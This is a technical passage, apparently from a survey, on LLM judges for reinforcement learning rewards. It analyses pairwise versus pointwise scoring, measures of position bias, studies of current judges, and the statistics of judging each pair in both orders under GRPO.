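Distractors are harder to identify in fiction. A confident tone is irrelevant to the number of paragraphs, but it may be essential to a character's voice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that comparing makes judges neglect the stated criteria than that they overvalue tone in stories. A preference for elaborate wording is a more direct concern for role-play, where a judge may mistake it for good characterisation.

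### Winners between near-equal responses

*The Coin Flip Judge?* uses competitive pairs that nobody has edited to mislead the judge. The two small GPT models scored the responses to its 29 questions and also compared each pair 50 times. On a 10-point scale, the average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still usually named a winner, though the prompt allowed ties. A tie was the most common verdict on three questions for one judge and on none for the other.

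When a judge repeated the comparison for a question, an average of 13.6% of its verdicts differed from its most common verdict, and for eight of the 29 questions the figure was above 20%. Position bias may explain part of this variation, because the order of the responses varied between trials. Setting the sampling temperature to zero reduced the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

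The paper concludes that comparisons can amplify differences that do not exist. This may be true of some pairs, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The paper tested whether one set of responses scored higher than the other across all questions, but two sets can have similar averages even if every pair is unequal. With noise of 0.6 points per rating and 50 ratings per response, two equally good responses would differ by about 0.1 points on average. The observed gaps were two to four times as large, so the judges' scores probably contained some small, consistent differences. The scores also averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better response to score higher.

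One judge gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on eight questions, and the other did so on ten. Choosing at random would almost never produce this, so the judges had a definite preference on these questions. However, repetition cannot show whether they were responding to quality or to something irrelevant.

### Why the findings are compatible

A small change to Thurstone's formula accounts for most of these results. Let Δq be the true advantage of response a in quality, and Δf the advantage that the judge gives it for irrelevant features:

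P(a beats b) = Φ((Δq + Δf) / σ)

Suppose a is better by 0.2, but b has a confident tone that shifts the judge's comparison by 0.3 in b's favor, so the sum is −0.1. A noisy judge with σ = 1 picks the better response 46% of the time, and a precise judge with σ = 0.1 picks it only 16% of the time. If the tone shifts the comparison by only 0.1, the sum is +0.1, and the precise judge is right 84% of the time, compared with 54% for the noisy one. If comparing reduces noise, it makes the judge's choices more consistent, which raises accuracy when the sum is positive and lowers it when the sum is negative.

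Comparing probably also changes the judge's preference itself. In this formula, reducing noise alone could never reverse which of two responses a judge usually favours. Yet *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that models with lower scores can beat models with higher scores in direct comparison. PREPAIR also supports this explanation, because it still ends in a comparison but corrects many of the wrong verdicts. When a judge sees both responses, it seems to give their most obvious differences more weight than it would if it evaluated each response separately.

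Prompted judges' near-chance results on WritingPreferenceBench also suggest that an advantage on ordinary pairs may not carry over to literary work, since seeing two texts at once does not improve a judge's taste.

### What a verdict leaves out

A verdict does not record how much better the winner is. Landesberg gives an example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge compared every pair without error, the responses would win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. Normalising each set of numbers as GRPO does gives these advantages:

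| True quality | Advantage from quality | Comparisons won | Advantage from wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.73 | 3 | 1.34 |
| 0.70 | −0.47 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.69 | −0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 0.68 | −0.69 | 0 | −1.34 |

When wins are the rewards, training encourages the second response even though its score is below the group's average and barely above the worst. It also discourages the last response nearly three times as strongly as the third, though their scores differ by only 0.01. So a method that uses comparisons to avoid exaggerated score differences can still exaggerate small differences between responses.

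Repeating the comparisons would recover some of this information, since a 0.90 response should beat a 0.70 response more often than a 0.70 response beats a 0.69 response. Another option is to ask the judge for the probability that one response is better. Landesberg found that the probabilities GPT-5 stated had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for probabilities derived from its output tokens. But once a response is almost certain to win, its probability of winning stays near 1 however large the gap becomes.

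A verdict also does not show whether both responses are bad. If all eight attempts to play Li Bai sound like a customer-service agent, comparisons will still find the least bad one. This matters less under GRPO, which also ignores the absolute level of scores. But if every response scores 1 out of 5, the group has no effect on training, whereas forced comparisons still produce winners for the policy to imitate. Without absolute scores, a developer also cannot use the rewards to see whether the policy is improving.

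### When to expect each format to win

Scoring is the better choice for explicit requirements, as in the formatting experiment, and when the size of a difference matters. It also requires fewer judge calls. Scoring eight responses takes eight calls, while comparing all 28 pairs in both orders takes 56.

Comparing should be more reliable than scoring when the responses are close in quality, nobody can break that quality down into definite criteria, and the judge's preferences are sound. The first two conditions are common in fiction and role-play, particularly once a policy's responses have become alike. The third is harder to ensure during training, because the policy is rewarded for anything the judge prefers. If slightly more ornate responses win most of their comparisons, later responses will tend to be more ornate, and training will produce the kind of distractors that Tripathi and colleagues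 added by hand.

The experiments described here all tested judges on fixed responses, so they do not measure how quickly that happens. But they suggest having the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them, at least when the judge is weak or the policy has started to produce showy text. With eight responses, this adds only eight calls to the 56.

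## What position bias is and how large it is

A comparison prompt has to put one response before the other, and position bias occurs when this order affects the judge's verdict. For two responses a and b, let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks a when a comes first, and p₂ the probability that it picks a when a comes second. Without position bias, p₁ = p₂ for every pair. If p₁ is larger, the judge favours the first slot on that pair, and if p₂ is larger, it favours the second.

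Position bias also affects pointwise scoring somewhat. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges choose a score from a rubric, some favor the first option listed and others the last. Much of this effect should cancel out because every response in a group is scored with the same list, whereas position bias in a pairwise comparison helps one response at the other's expense.

### Consistency, direction and noise

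Researchers usually test for position bias by judging each pair twice and exchanging the two responses the second time. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the same response wins both times. When the verdict flips, the judge has picked the same slot twice, and the direction of the bias is the slot that gains from most of these flips. Noise is how often the verdict changes when the judge sees the same pair again in the same order. Two imaginary judges, each comparing 100 pairs without the option of a tie, show why all three matter:

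| Outcome for 100 pairs | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same response wins in both orders | 70 | 70 |
| First slot wins in both orders | 15 | 30 |
| Second slot wins in both orders | 15 | 0 |
| Verdict changes when the same order is repeated | 30 | 0 |

Suppose two judges, X and Y, each have a consistency of 70%, meaning that they prefer the same response in both orders on 70% of pairs. Judge X is only noisy, since its verdicts change as often when the same order is repeated as when the order is swapped, and the changes favour neither slot. Judge Y has no noise, and whenever its verdict changes with the order, it picks whichever response comes first. A judge could also favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, so an even split between the slots does not rule out bias. Only repeated runs in the same order would distinguish this from noise.

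Noise alone cannot push a judge's expected consistency below 50%. If the judge picks response a with the same probability p in both orders, the two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that changes its verdict on more than half of a large set of pairs when the order is swapped must therefore favor one slot on at least some of them.

Some real judges, like Judge Y, are highly repeatable but still have position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured both properties in 16 judges. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a score of 0.992, but its position-bias score was 0.192, nearly twice the researchers' chosen threshold of 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and 0.125 for position bias. Setting a judge's temperature to zero and confirming that it repeats itself therefore doesn't test for position bias.

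### Early measurements

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made position bias widely known in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders.

When each pair of answers was judged in both orders, GPT-4 preferred the same answer on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Nearly all the inconsistent judgments favoured whichever answer was shown first. GPT-4 chose the first position in both orders on 30.0% of pairs and the second on 5.0%, while Claude-v1 chose the first on 75.0% and the second on none.

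Some of this bias was a preference for a name. The prompt called the two answers Assistant A and Assistant B. When the researchers swapped these names, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and most of its inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown second. GPT-4's results hardly changed.

Zheng and colleagues point out that this was a hard test, because the two answers were very similar and sometimes even people could not tell which was better. The judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, but a small difference was enough to make them pick a winner, often based on its position.

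Lin Shi and colleagues studied position bias more systematically in *Judging the Judges* (preprint 2024, conference proceedings 2025), which covered judges that rank longer lists as well as pairs. They measured each judge in three ways. Repetition stability is the agreement between repeated runs in the same order. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the other two measures. Position consistency is how often the judge selects the same response after the responses swap places, and preference fairness is how far the judge favours one slot. According to Pan and colleagues, the main finding is that position bias depends on the task and is greatest when the two responses are close in quality.

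### Why close pairs flip most

A small addition to the Bradley-Terry formula explains this finding. Statisticians have included order effects in such models since the 1970s, as *DIAL* (2026) notes. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use a version with two quantities. One, θ, is the judge's preference for response a over b on their content. The other, β, is the judge's preference for the first slot, and is negative if the judge prefers the second. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that a wins are

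2(θ + β) when a comes first, and 2(θ − β) when a comes second.

Suppose β = 0.5. If the two responses are equally good (θ = 0), response a wins 73% of the time in the first slot and 27% in the second, a difference of 46 percentage points. If a is much better (θ = 2), it wins 99% of the time in the first slot and 95% in the second, a difference of 4 points. The slot preference is equally strong in both cases, but it rarely changes the verdict when one response is much better.

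The same formula separates bias from noise. If the two verdicts are independent, the first slot wins both times with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and the second slot does so with probability (1 − p₁)p₂. The ratio of these probabilities is e^(4β), because θ cancels. The first slot's share of the flips therefore depends only on the slot preference, while the number of flips also depends on how close the responses are. With β = 0.5, 61% of equal pairs flip, but 50% would flip even with β = 0. Low consistency on close pairs is therefore partly due to noise, and the direction of the flips is better evidence of bias than their number.

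Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured both effects on 200 excerpts from school reading material, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays, which people had scored from 1 to 6. Six fairly small judges compared each pair in both orders. The consistency figures below are for the reading excerpts. "Closest" and "furthest" are the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in the human ratings.

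| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest pairs | Furthest pairs | First slot's share of flips, excerpts | First slot's share of flips, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
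| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 99% | 86% |

Every judge was much less consistent on close pairs. The two GPT-5.4 models show the contrast between judges X and Y in practice. Their consistency on the excerpts was statistically indistinguishable, but the smaller model's flips were split between favouring the first slot and favouring the second, while almost all of the larger model's flips favoured the first.

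More surprisingly, four of the six judges favoured the first slot on the excerpts but the second on the essays. Developers therefore cannot assume that a judge will favour the same slot on different tasks.

### How large the bias is in current judges

Zhang and colleagues asked three judges to compare pairs of machine-written summaries, drawn from 100 news articles, and say which summary of the same article was better. The judges replied with a single letter, which could indicate a tie, at a sampling temperature of zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first on only one. Its verdicts differed in some other way on another 113 pairs, such as a winner in one order and a tie in the other. The main experiment used 1,000 pairs, so if these counts cover all of them, Haiku picked the same summary both times, or called a tie both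 times, on less than a tenth of the pairs.

GPT-4o-mini picked the second summary in both orders on 273 pairs and the first on 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the second on 68 pairs and the first on 38, and its estimated slot preference was too close to zero for the data to establish a bias. The estimates of β were −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For GPT-4o-mini, the formula predicts that the first slot gets about 9% of the flips, which matches the count of 27 out of 300. A judge with Claude Haiku 4.5's β would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time.

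Larger models also show position bias. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested eight of them on 258 conversations in which a chatbot's answer contained an advertisement. They made four versions of each answer, placing the advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The models compared the versions in pairs, answering six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. The researchers then swapped the order of the two versions in the prompt and repeated the evaluation.

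Their measure, swap error, is the percentage of verdicts that are inconsistent after this exchange. To be consistent, a preference for A must become a preference for B, and a tie must remain a tie. Swap error averaged 31.4%, and even the best judge's was 24.4%. The table gives each judge's average over all six questions, with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored. The last column gives the share of winners that were in the first slot when the judge chose the better version overall.

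| Judge | Swap error | First slot's share of wins, labelled / unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 | 24.4% | 47% / 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.5% | 49% / 49% |
| Kimi-K3 | 26.1% | 47% / 48% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.9% | 37% / 35% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 31.0% | 42% / 41% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 36.7% | 39% / 39% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 36.7% | 54% / 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.1% | 36% / 37% |

Only Llama-4-Maverick favoured the first slot. GPT-5.4 was the only judge without a measurable overall preference for either slot, although about a quarter of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped. Some of these changes may have been noise, because Ai and colleagues ran each order only once. The human annotators saw the versions in random order and, excluding ties, picked the left one about 51% of the time.

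Swap error depended as much on the question as on the judge. With labelled advertisements, GPT-5.4's swap error was 12.7% when asked which version read more smoothly, but 51.6% when asked which advertisement a person would be more likely to click. The prompt told judges to declare a tie whenever they were uncertain. On overall preference, no judge declared one in more than about 5% of cases, so uncertain judges mostly picked a winner.

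These pairs were unusually close, with the same answer and nearly the same advertisement in both versions, so the 31.4% swap error is not an estimate for ordinary chatbot responses. But long texts that are not near-copies can produce even more flips. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini picked the same slot in both orders on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-5.2 did so on 55.6% in another. Noise cannot account for these figures, because a judge choosing at random would pick the same slot in both orders on about 50% of pairs.

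### Whether stronger or reasoning judges are less biased

Stronger judges are less affected by position bias on average, but the exceptions are too large for a developer to rely on a judge's strength alone. In the early test, GPT-4 was far more consistent than GPT-3.5. In the experiments with school texts, Gemma-3-12B was much more consistent than Gemma-3-4B on both sets, and the larger Ministral model was slightly more consistent than the smaller one. But GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent than GPT-5.4-nano on the essays, and GPT-5.2, though much newer than GPT-4, still depended heavily on order when judging long texts.

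Comparisons between studies are risky because the tasks, prompts and definitions of a flip all differ. GPT-4o-mini, for example, picked the same slot in both orders on 300 pairs of news summaries, probably out of 1,000, but on more than three-quarters of the pairs of long texts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the first response won most of GPT-4o-mini's trials on 21 of 29 questions, compared with 17 for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper treats this as a real difference between the judges, but with so few questions a gap of four could easily be chance.

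There is less evidence on how reasoning affects position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges that wrote out their reasoning with judges that answered directly, and measured how much their verdicts changed when the order changed. In pairwise comparisons, judges that answered directly always had a smaller average squared change, which gives most weight to large swings, but sometimes had a larger average absolute change. Written reasoning was therefore associated with more extreme cases of position bias. But when judges ranked whole lists, an intermediate reasoning step reduced the bias.

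The two sets of results on current judges measure only quick verdicts. The summary prompt allowed only a letter, and the advertising prompt prohibited step-by-step analysis and limited each reason to fewer than 15 words. The results therefore don't show how order affects a judge that first reasons at length, which might be more or less sensitive to it. Fine-tuning a model specifically for judging does not guarantee neutrality, since *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that its own trained judge preferred the first answer.

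### Possible causes

Zheng and colleagues suspected that the bias came either from the training data or from the way these models process text. Most language models process each token using only the text up to that point, so the first response can affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. The model also encodes the position of each token, and the second response is closer to where the verdict appears. Either asymmetry could give one response more influence on the verdict.

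Training data could have a similar effect. If the better option tends to come last in the comparisons a model is trained on, the model may learn to favor the last option. It may also learn to associate labels with quality, as Claude-v1's bias toward the name "Assistant A" suggests.

GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first position on reading excerpts and the second on essays, so architecture alone does not explain the direction of the bias. Results can also conflict within the same generation of models. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* gives ChatGPT as an example of a judge that prefers the second position, but GPT-3.5, the model that first powered ChatGPT, preferred the first in the MT-Bench test.

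Further training can also reduce the imbalance without changing the architecture. Before Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on human comparisons of labelled advertisements, the model identified 78% of the cases in which people preferred version B but only 20% of those in which they preferred version A. Training on the comparisons in both orders changed these figures to 67% and 49%. Most plausibly, the architecture lets order affect the verdict, while training and the particular texts determine which position benefits.

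Changing a model's internals could test only part of this explanation. If an engineer let each response draw on the other equally and gave both the same position numbers, the model would have no information about order apart from the labels, so position bias would have to disappear. This would confirm how order affects the verdict, but not why the model came to favour one slot.

### Why the bias matters in training

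During reinforcement learning, the judge compares responses from a single policy, which tend to be close in quality. The test by Zheng and colleagues resembles this more than most later tests do, because both answers came from the same model. The best judge at the time was consistent on only 65% of those pairs. Current judges may well do better, but the comparisons also become harder as training proceeds.

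Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs are less serious than they look. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of the excerpt pairs, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the human one, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. Across all judges and both sets of texts, consistency on the furthest pairs correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90), while consistency on the closest pairs correlated only weakly (0.25). A judge can rank 200 varied texts fairly well as long as it gets the easy pairs right.

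A group of eight responses from one policy may contain no easy pairs. Suppose all eight are equally good, the software compares each pair once with the lower-numbered response first, and the judge always picks the response shown first. Response 1 wins seven comparisons, response 2 wins six, and response 8 wins none. GRPO's normalisation turns these wins into advantages from +1.53 to −1.53, so the policy receives a full-strength update based entirely on the numbering. A judge that picks the first response only 73% of the time would still give response 1 an average of 5.1 wins and response 8 an average of 1.9.

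The numbering is usually unrelated to quality, so these errors mostly cancel over many groups, but they add a lot of noise to each update. The errors do not cancel if the slot depends on where a response came from. Suppose a fixed reference response always comes first and the policy's response always comes second, with a judge whose β is −2.35. A policy response as good as the reference would win 99% of the time, and one with θ = −1 relative to the reference would still win 94% of the time. Without position bias, these figures would be 50% and 12%. The bias would shrink the difference from 38 percentage points to about five, so the optimiser would receive nearly equal rewards for responses of clearly different quality.

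## What judging in both orders removes and what it leaves

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. Swapping the order can separate a preference for a response from a preference for a position, because only the first follows the response when it moves.

### How the slot preference cancels

As before, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the judge picks response a in the first and the second slot. Their log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], are

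d + b when a comes first, and d − b when a comes second.

This is the *BayesJudge* formula with shorter names. The judge's preference for a based on content is d = 2θ, and its preference for the first slot is b = 2β. Half the sum of the two log-odds is d, and half their difference is b.

Suppose response a wins 82% of the time in the first slot and 38% in the second. The log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, so d = 0.5 and b = 1. Without the slot preference, this judge would pick response a 62% of the time.

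For a single pair, this is only arithmetic, because any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 yield a d and a b, whatever causes the bias. The slot preference therefore cancels even if it varies from pair to pair or changes direction between tasks.

However, developers rarely average log-odds, because they would need precise probabilities from the judge. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 are nearly equal, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 9.2, and mistaking one for the other shifts d by about 1.15, more than twice the preference in the example. The calibration errors Landesberg reports for GPT-5 suggest that such mistakes are likely. Judges that reason in writing add another difficulty, because their reasoning usually settles the verdict before they state it. The probability of the verdict token is then close to 0 or 1, even if a second attempt would have ended differently.

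It is simpler to average the probabilities, or to average the verdicts themselves. *DIAL* proves that this keeps the direction of the preference but moves it closer to 50%. In the example, the average of 82% and 38% is 60%, slightly below the correct 62%. If b were 3, a would win 97% of the time in the first slot and 8% in the second, for an average of only 52%. In general,

p_avg − ½ = (p_d − ½) × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²), with t = tanh(b/2) and u = tanh(d/2),

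where p_d is the probability without slot bias. For d = 0.5, the last factor is 0.80 when b = 1 and 0.19 when b = 3.

The factor depends on b, so it can differ between pairs. A constant factor would do little harm, since GRPO's normalisation removes the scale of the rewards, but a varying one can change which response ranks higher. A response with d = 0.5 and no slot bias gets an average of 62%, while one with d = 0.8 and b = 3 gets 54%. The second response earns the lower reward even though the judge prefers it more strongly to its opponent.

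Averaged probabilities also generally don't fit any single set of scores exactly. For example, if three responses have true scores of 4, 2 and 0 and the judge has b = 3, the log-odds of the averaged probabilities are 0.54 for each pair of neighbours. A single set of scores would therefore put the best response 1.07 ahead of the worst, but the log-odds for that pair are 1.86. *DIAL* adds that scores can still fit fairly well, particularly when the bias is small.

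### Keeping only the verdicts that agree

Another option is to accept a winner only if it wins in both orders. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds that the accepted winner is a are

p₁p₂ / [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] = e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

The slot bias drops out completely. It affects only how many pairs produce a winner, as the figures for d = 0.5 show:

| Slot bias b | a wins when first | a wins when second | Verdicts disagree | a's share of agreed wins |
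|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 47% | 73% |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 58% | 73% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 90% | 73% |

The bias reduces the amount of usable data but does not change the direction of the result. The 73% share is higher than the 62% for a single unbiased verdict because two independent verdicts that agree are stronger evidence than one.

Independence is a strong assumption, since the same model judges the same two texts both times and may make the same errors. In the extreme case, with b = 0 and identical noise in both calls, a would win 62% of the time and the verdicts would always agree, so the second would add no information.

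### Comparing the rules

When the judge has to name a winner, counting a disagreement between the two orders as a tie worth half a win is the same as averaging the two verdicts. The rules differ only if the developer discards ties. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use both versions in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their judge, Rubric-ARM, has two 8-billion-parameter models: one writes a rubric for the prompt, and the other uses it to compare two responses. During reinforcement learning, a response earns half a point for each order in which it wins. For direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without computing rewards, they keep only pairs with the same winner in both orders.

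A cheaper rule is to judge each pair once and choose the order at random. The expected verdict is the same as with averaging, but a single verdict is noisier. The table compares the rules for d = 0.5 and b = 1, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

| Rule | Calls per pair | Average reward for a | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, a always first | 1 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| One order, chosen at random | 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
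| Both orders, half a win for a disagreement | 2 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Ten votes, five in each order | 10 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Both orders, disagreements discarded | 2 | 0.73, from 42% of pairs | 0.44 |

Part of the advantage of judging in both orders comes from making two calls. Two calls that each use a random order have a standard deviation of 0.35, only slightly worse than the 0.31 from judging in both orders. With b = 3, the standard deviation is still 0.35 for random orders but 0.16 for both orders, so exact balance matters much more when the judge is strongly biased. When the judge is nearly unbiased, it may be better to judge each pair once in a random order and use the saved calls on more prompts.

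Judging in both orders does not fully compensate for position bias, because the bias makes the judge's preference harder to detect. Averaging both verdicts takes about six times as many pairs at b = 3 as at b = 0 to establish that preference equally well.

Developers can also balance the order across a group. In the earlier example, a judge that always picked the first of two equally good responses gave response 1 seven wins and response 8 none. If each of the eight responses comes first in three or four of its seven comparisons, each wins three or four times. GRPO's normalisation still turns this one-win difference into advantages of −1 and +1. With nine responses, each can come first in exactly four of its eight comparisons, which makes all the advantages zero. Judging every pair in both orders makes them zero for any group size, but requires twice as many judgements.

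Judging every pair in a group of eight in both orders takes 56 calls, so a run the size of Cao and colleagues', with 12,800 groups, would need 716,800 calls. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a cost of about $0.001 per pair for two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detailed prompt, and about $0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, the run would cost about $360 with Gemini and $5,400 with Claude. Comparing fewer pairs reduces the cost proportionally.

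### What an order-induced tie hides

Two responses that tie because the verdicts conflict may still differ in quality. In the example with b = 3, the judge has a definite preference on content, but its two verdicts conflict 90% of the time. Each conflict gives a reward of half a win, the same as if the judge had no preference between the responses.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the loss more abrupt. A perfectly repeatable judge picks the first response whenever d + b (or −d + b, with the order swapped) is positive. It therefore picks the same winner in both orders only if d is larger than b in absolute value. Every closer pair becomes a tie, and repeating the calls does not help because the verdicts never change. A noisier judge would sometimes reveal its preference on those pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually picked whichever news summary came second, so it would give the optimiser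 very little to use on a task like that.

Losing these pairs is usually better than rewarding responses for their slot. If every pair in a group ties, all the rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the policy. But if almost every pair ties, GRPO can turn a single verdict into large advantages, because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that 27 of the 28 comparisons in a group of eight are ties. Counting a tie as half a win, the winner of the remaining comparison has 4 wins, the loser has 3 and the other six responses have 3.5 each. The standard deviation is 0.25, so the winner gets an advantage of +2 and the loser −2. Both are larger in magnitude than any advantage in the example where the numbering determined every win. That one verdict may well be noise, so a developer who uses this rule has good reason to skip groups with very few decided pairs or to stop dividing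 by the standard deviation.

### Preferences that move with the response

Swapping the order removes none of d, the judge's preference, which can differ from quality. Length, formatting, an authoritative tone and familiar wording stay with a response when its position changes, so no rule for combining the two orders removes their effects.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured the two parts separately. They had three language models judge responses from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several responses each and scores from GPT-4. For each prompt, they chose a fairly good response as an anchor and had the judges compare other responses with it. Verdicts ran from +2, when the response in the first slot was much better, to −2, when the second was. For 500 responses per judge, they ran both orders and calculated

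verdict with the response first = q + b, verdict with the response second = −q + b

where q is the average preference for the response over the anchor and b is the preference for the first slot, now in points on this scale. A negative q is expected, because the anchor was better than average.

| Judge | Preference for the response, q | Slot preference, b | Correlation of q with GPT-4's score gap | Ties when a response met itself |
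|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | 0.10 | 42.3% |

Removing the position bias b leaves a preference that tracks the reference scores moderately well for DeepSeek and Qwen but barely tracks them for Nemotron. Judging in both orders would stop Nemotron from rewarding the first slot, but it would not improve the model's judgment of quality. The values of b are approximate because the decomposition treats the five verdicts as evenly spaced and cannot represent a preference beyond +2 or −2. The reference scores came from another language model, GPT-4, so a low correlation with them is only indirect evidence about human taste.

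The last column shows the same pattern that Zheng and colleagues found in earlier judges. DeepSeek and Qwen almost always declared a tie when both slots held the same text, yet both favoured the second slot when the texts differed. Soumik used identical responses to measure position bias in five judges, found a bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and called it negligible. His test shows that these judges can recognise identical responses, but it does not rule out a preference for one slot when the responses differ. He also acknowledges that some of the judges reversed their verdicts when the order changed.

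Gondara and colleagues also ran a tournament that compared every pair of responses to a prompt once, always placing the earlier-listed response first. The listing order was almost unrelated to quality. With four responses, DeepSeek still chose the last-listed one for 44.6% of prompts, and Nemotron chose the first-listed one for 67.5%, compared with the 25% expected without position effects. These results show the numbering problem described in the previous section. Even so, small models fine-tuned on DeepSeek's tournament winners beat models trained on randomly chosen responses, according to three of four evaluating judges. But the experiment used the winners as training examples, and DeepSeek was one of the less biased judges, so the result provides little evidence about rewards from a judge like Nemotron.

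Soumik found that judging in both orders barely changed judges' preference for markdown. He wrote pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. He scored each judge by the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose. Four of the five judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Judging in both orders changed these scores by at most 0.06. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four high-scoring judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, so readability probably does not explain the whole preference.

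Keeping only verdicts that agree in both orders makes a judge's mistaken preferences more consistent, as any reduction in noise would. If a is slightly better but its opponent's ornate style sways the judge enough to make d = −0.2, a wins 45% of single verdicts without position bias, but only 40% of the agreed verdicts when the two orders are judged independently.

Judging in both orders only partly cancels effects that depend on both the response and its slot. Suppose the judge has no preference between two responses, except that the more elaborate one gains 1 in log-odds when it comes second. Its log-odds are 0 in the first slot and 1 in the second, which gives d = 0.5 and b = −0.5. Half of the effect remains in d, and no later calculation can separate it from a real preference.

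### Swapping compared with better prompts

Soumik compared several ways of reducing bias on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, the test with misleading responses. The simplest method used a short prompt in both orders and declared a tie when the verdicts disagreed. A combined method did the same with a longer prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels:

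| Judge | MT-Bench: one order | MT-Bench: both orders | MT-Bench: both, longer prompt | LLMBar: one order | LLMBar: both orders | LLMBar: both, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
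| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, swapping alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 4.7 points and the other judges' scores by 0.7 to 3 points. Even Flash's gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On LLMBar, swapping alone lowered every judge's score, by between 1.5 and 11.1 points. The study's text gives a range of 3 to 13 points, but the 13-point loss was for Llama with the longer prompt.

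Soumik concludes that swapping is harmful on adversarial tests because correct verdicts become ties. This describes the scores correctly, but the scoring made a loss almost inevitable. Every LLMBar item has a better response, so a tie always counts as wrong. Adding a second order can therefore turn a correct verdict into a tie but can't make a wrong verdict correct, so apart from small random differences between runs, the score could only fall. Some of MT-Bench's human labels are ties, so an extra tie there can sometimes be correct.

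A tie lowers a judge's accuracy, but in training it can count as half a win. For example, a judge that sees each pair in one order might be right on 73 of 100 pairs and wrong on 27. When it judges both orders, it might be right on 62, wrong on 16 and undecided on 22. Its accuracy has fallen by 11 points, but with ties worth half a win, the better response still earns 0.73 on average, and the judge is right on 79% of the pairs it decides. A drop in accuracy on LLMBar therefore does not show that swapping would harm a policy. It does show how often the judge's correct verdicts depended on the order, which is a good reason to look for a better judge or prompt.

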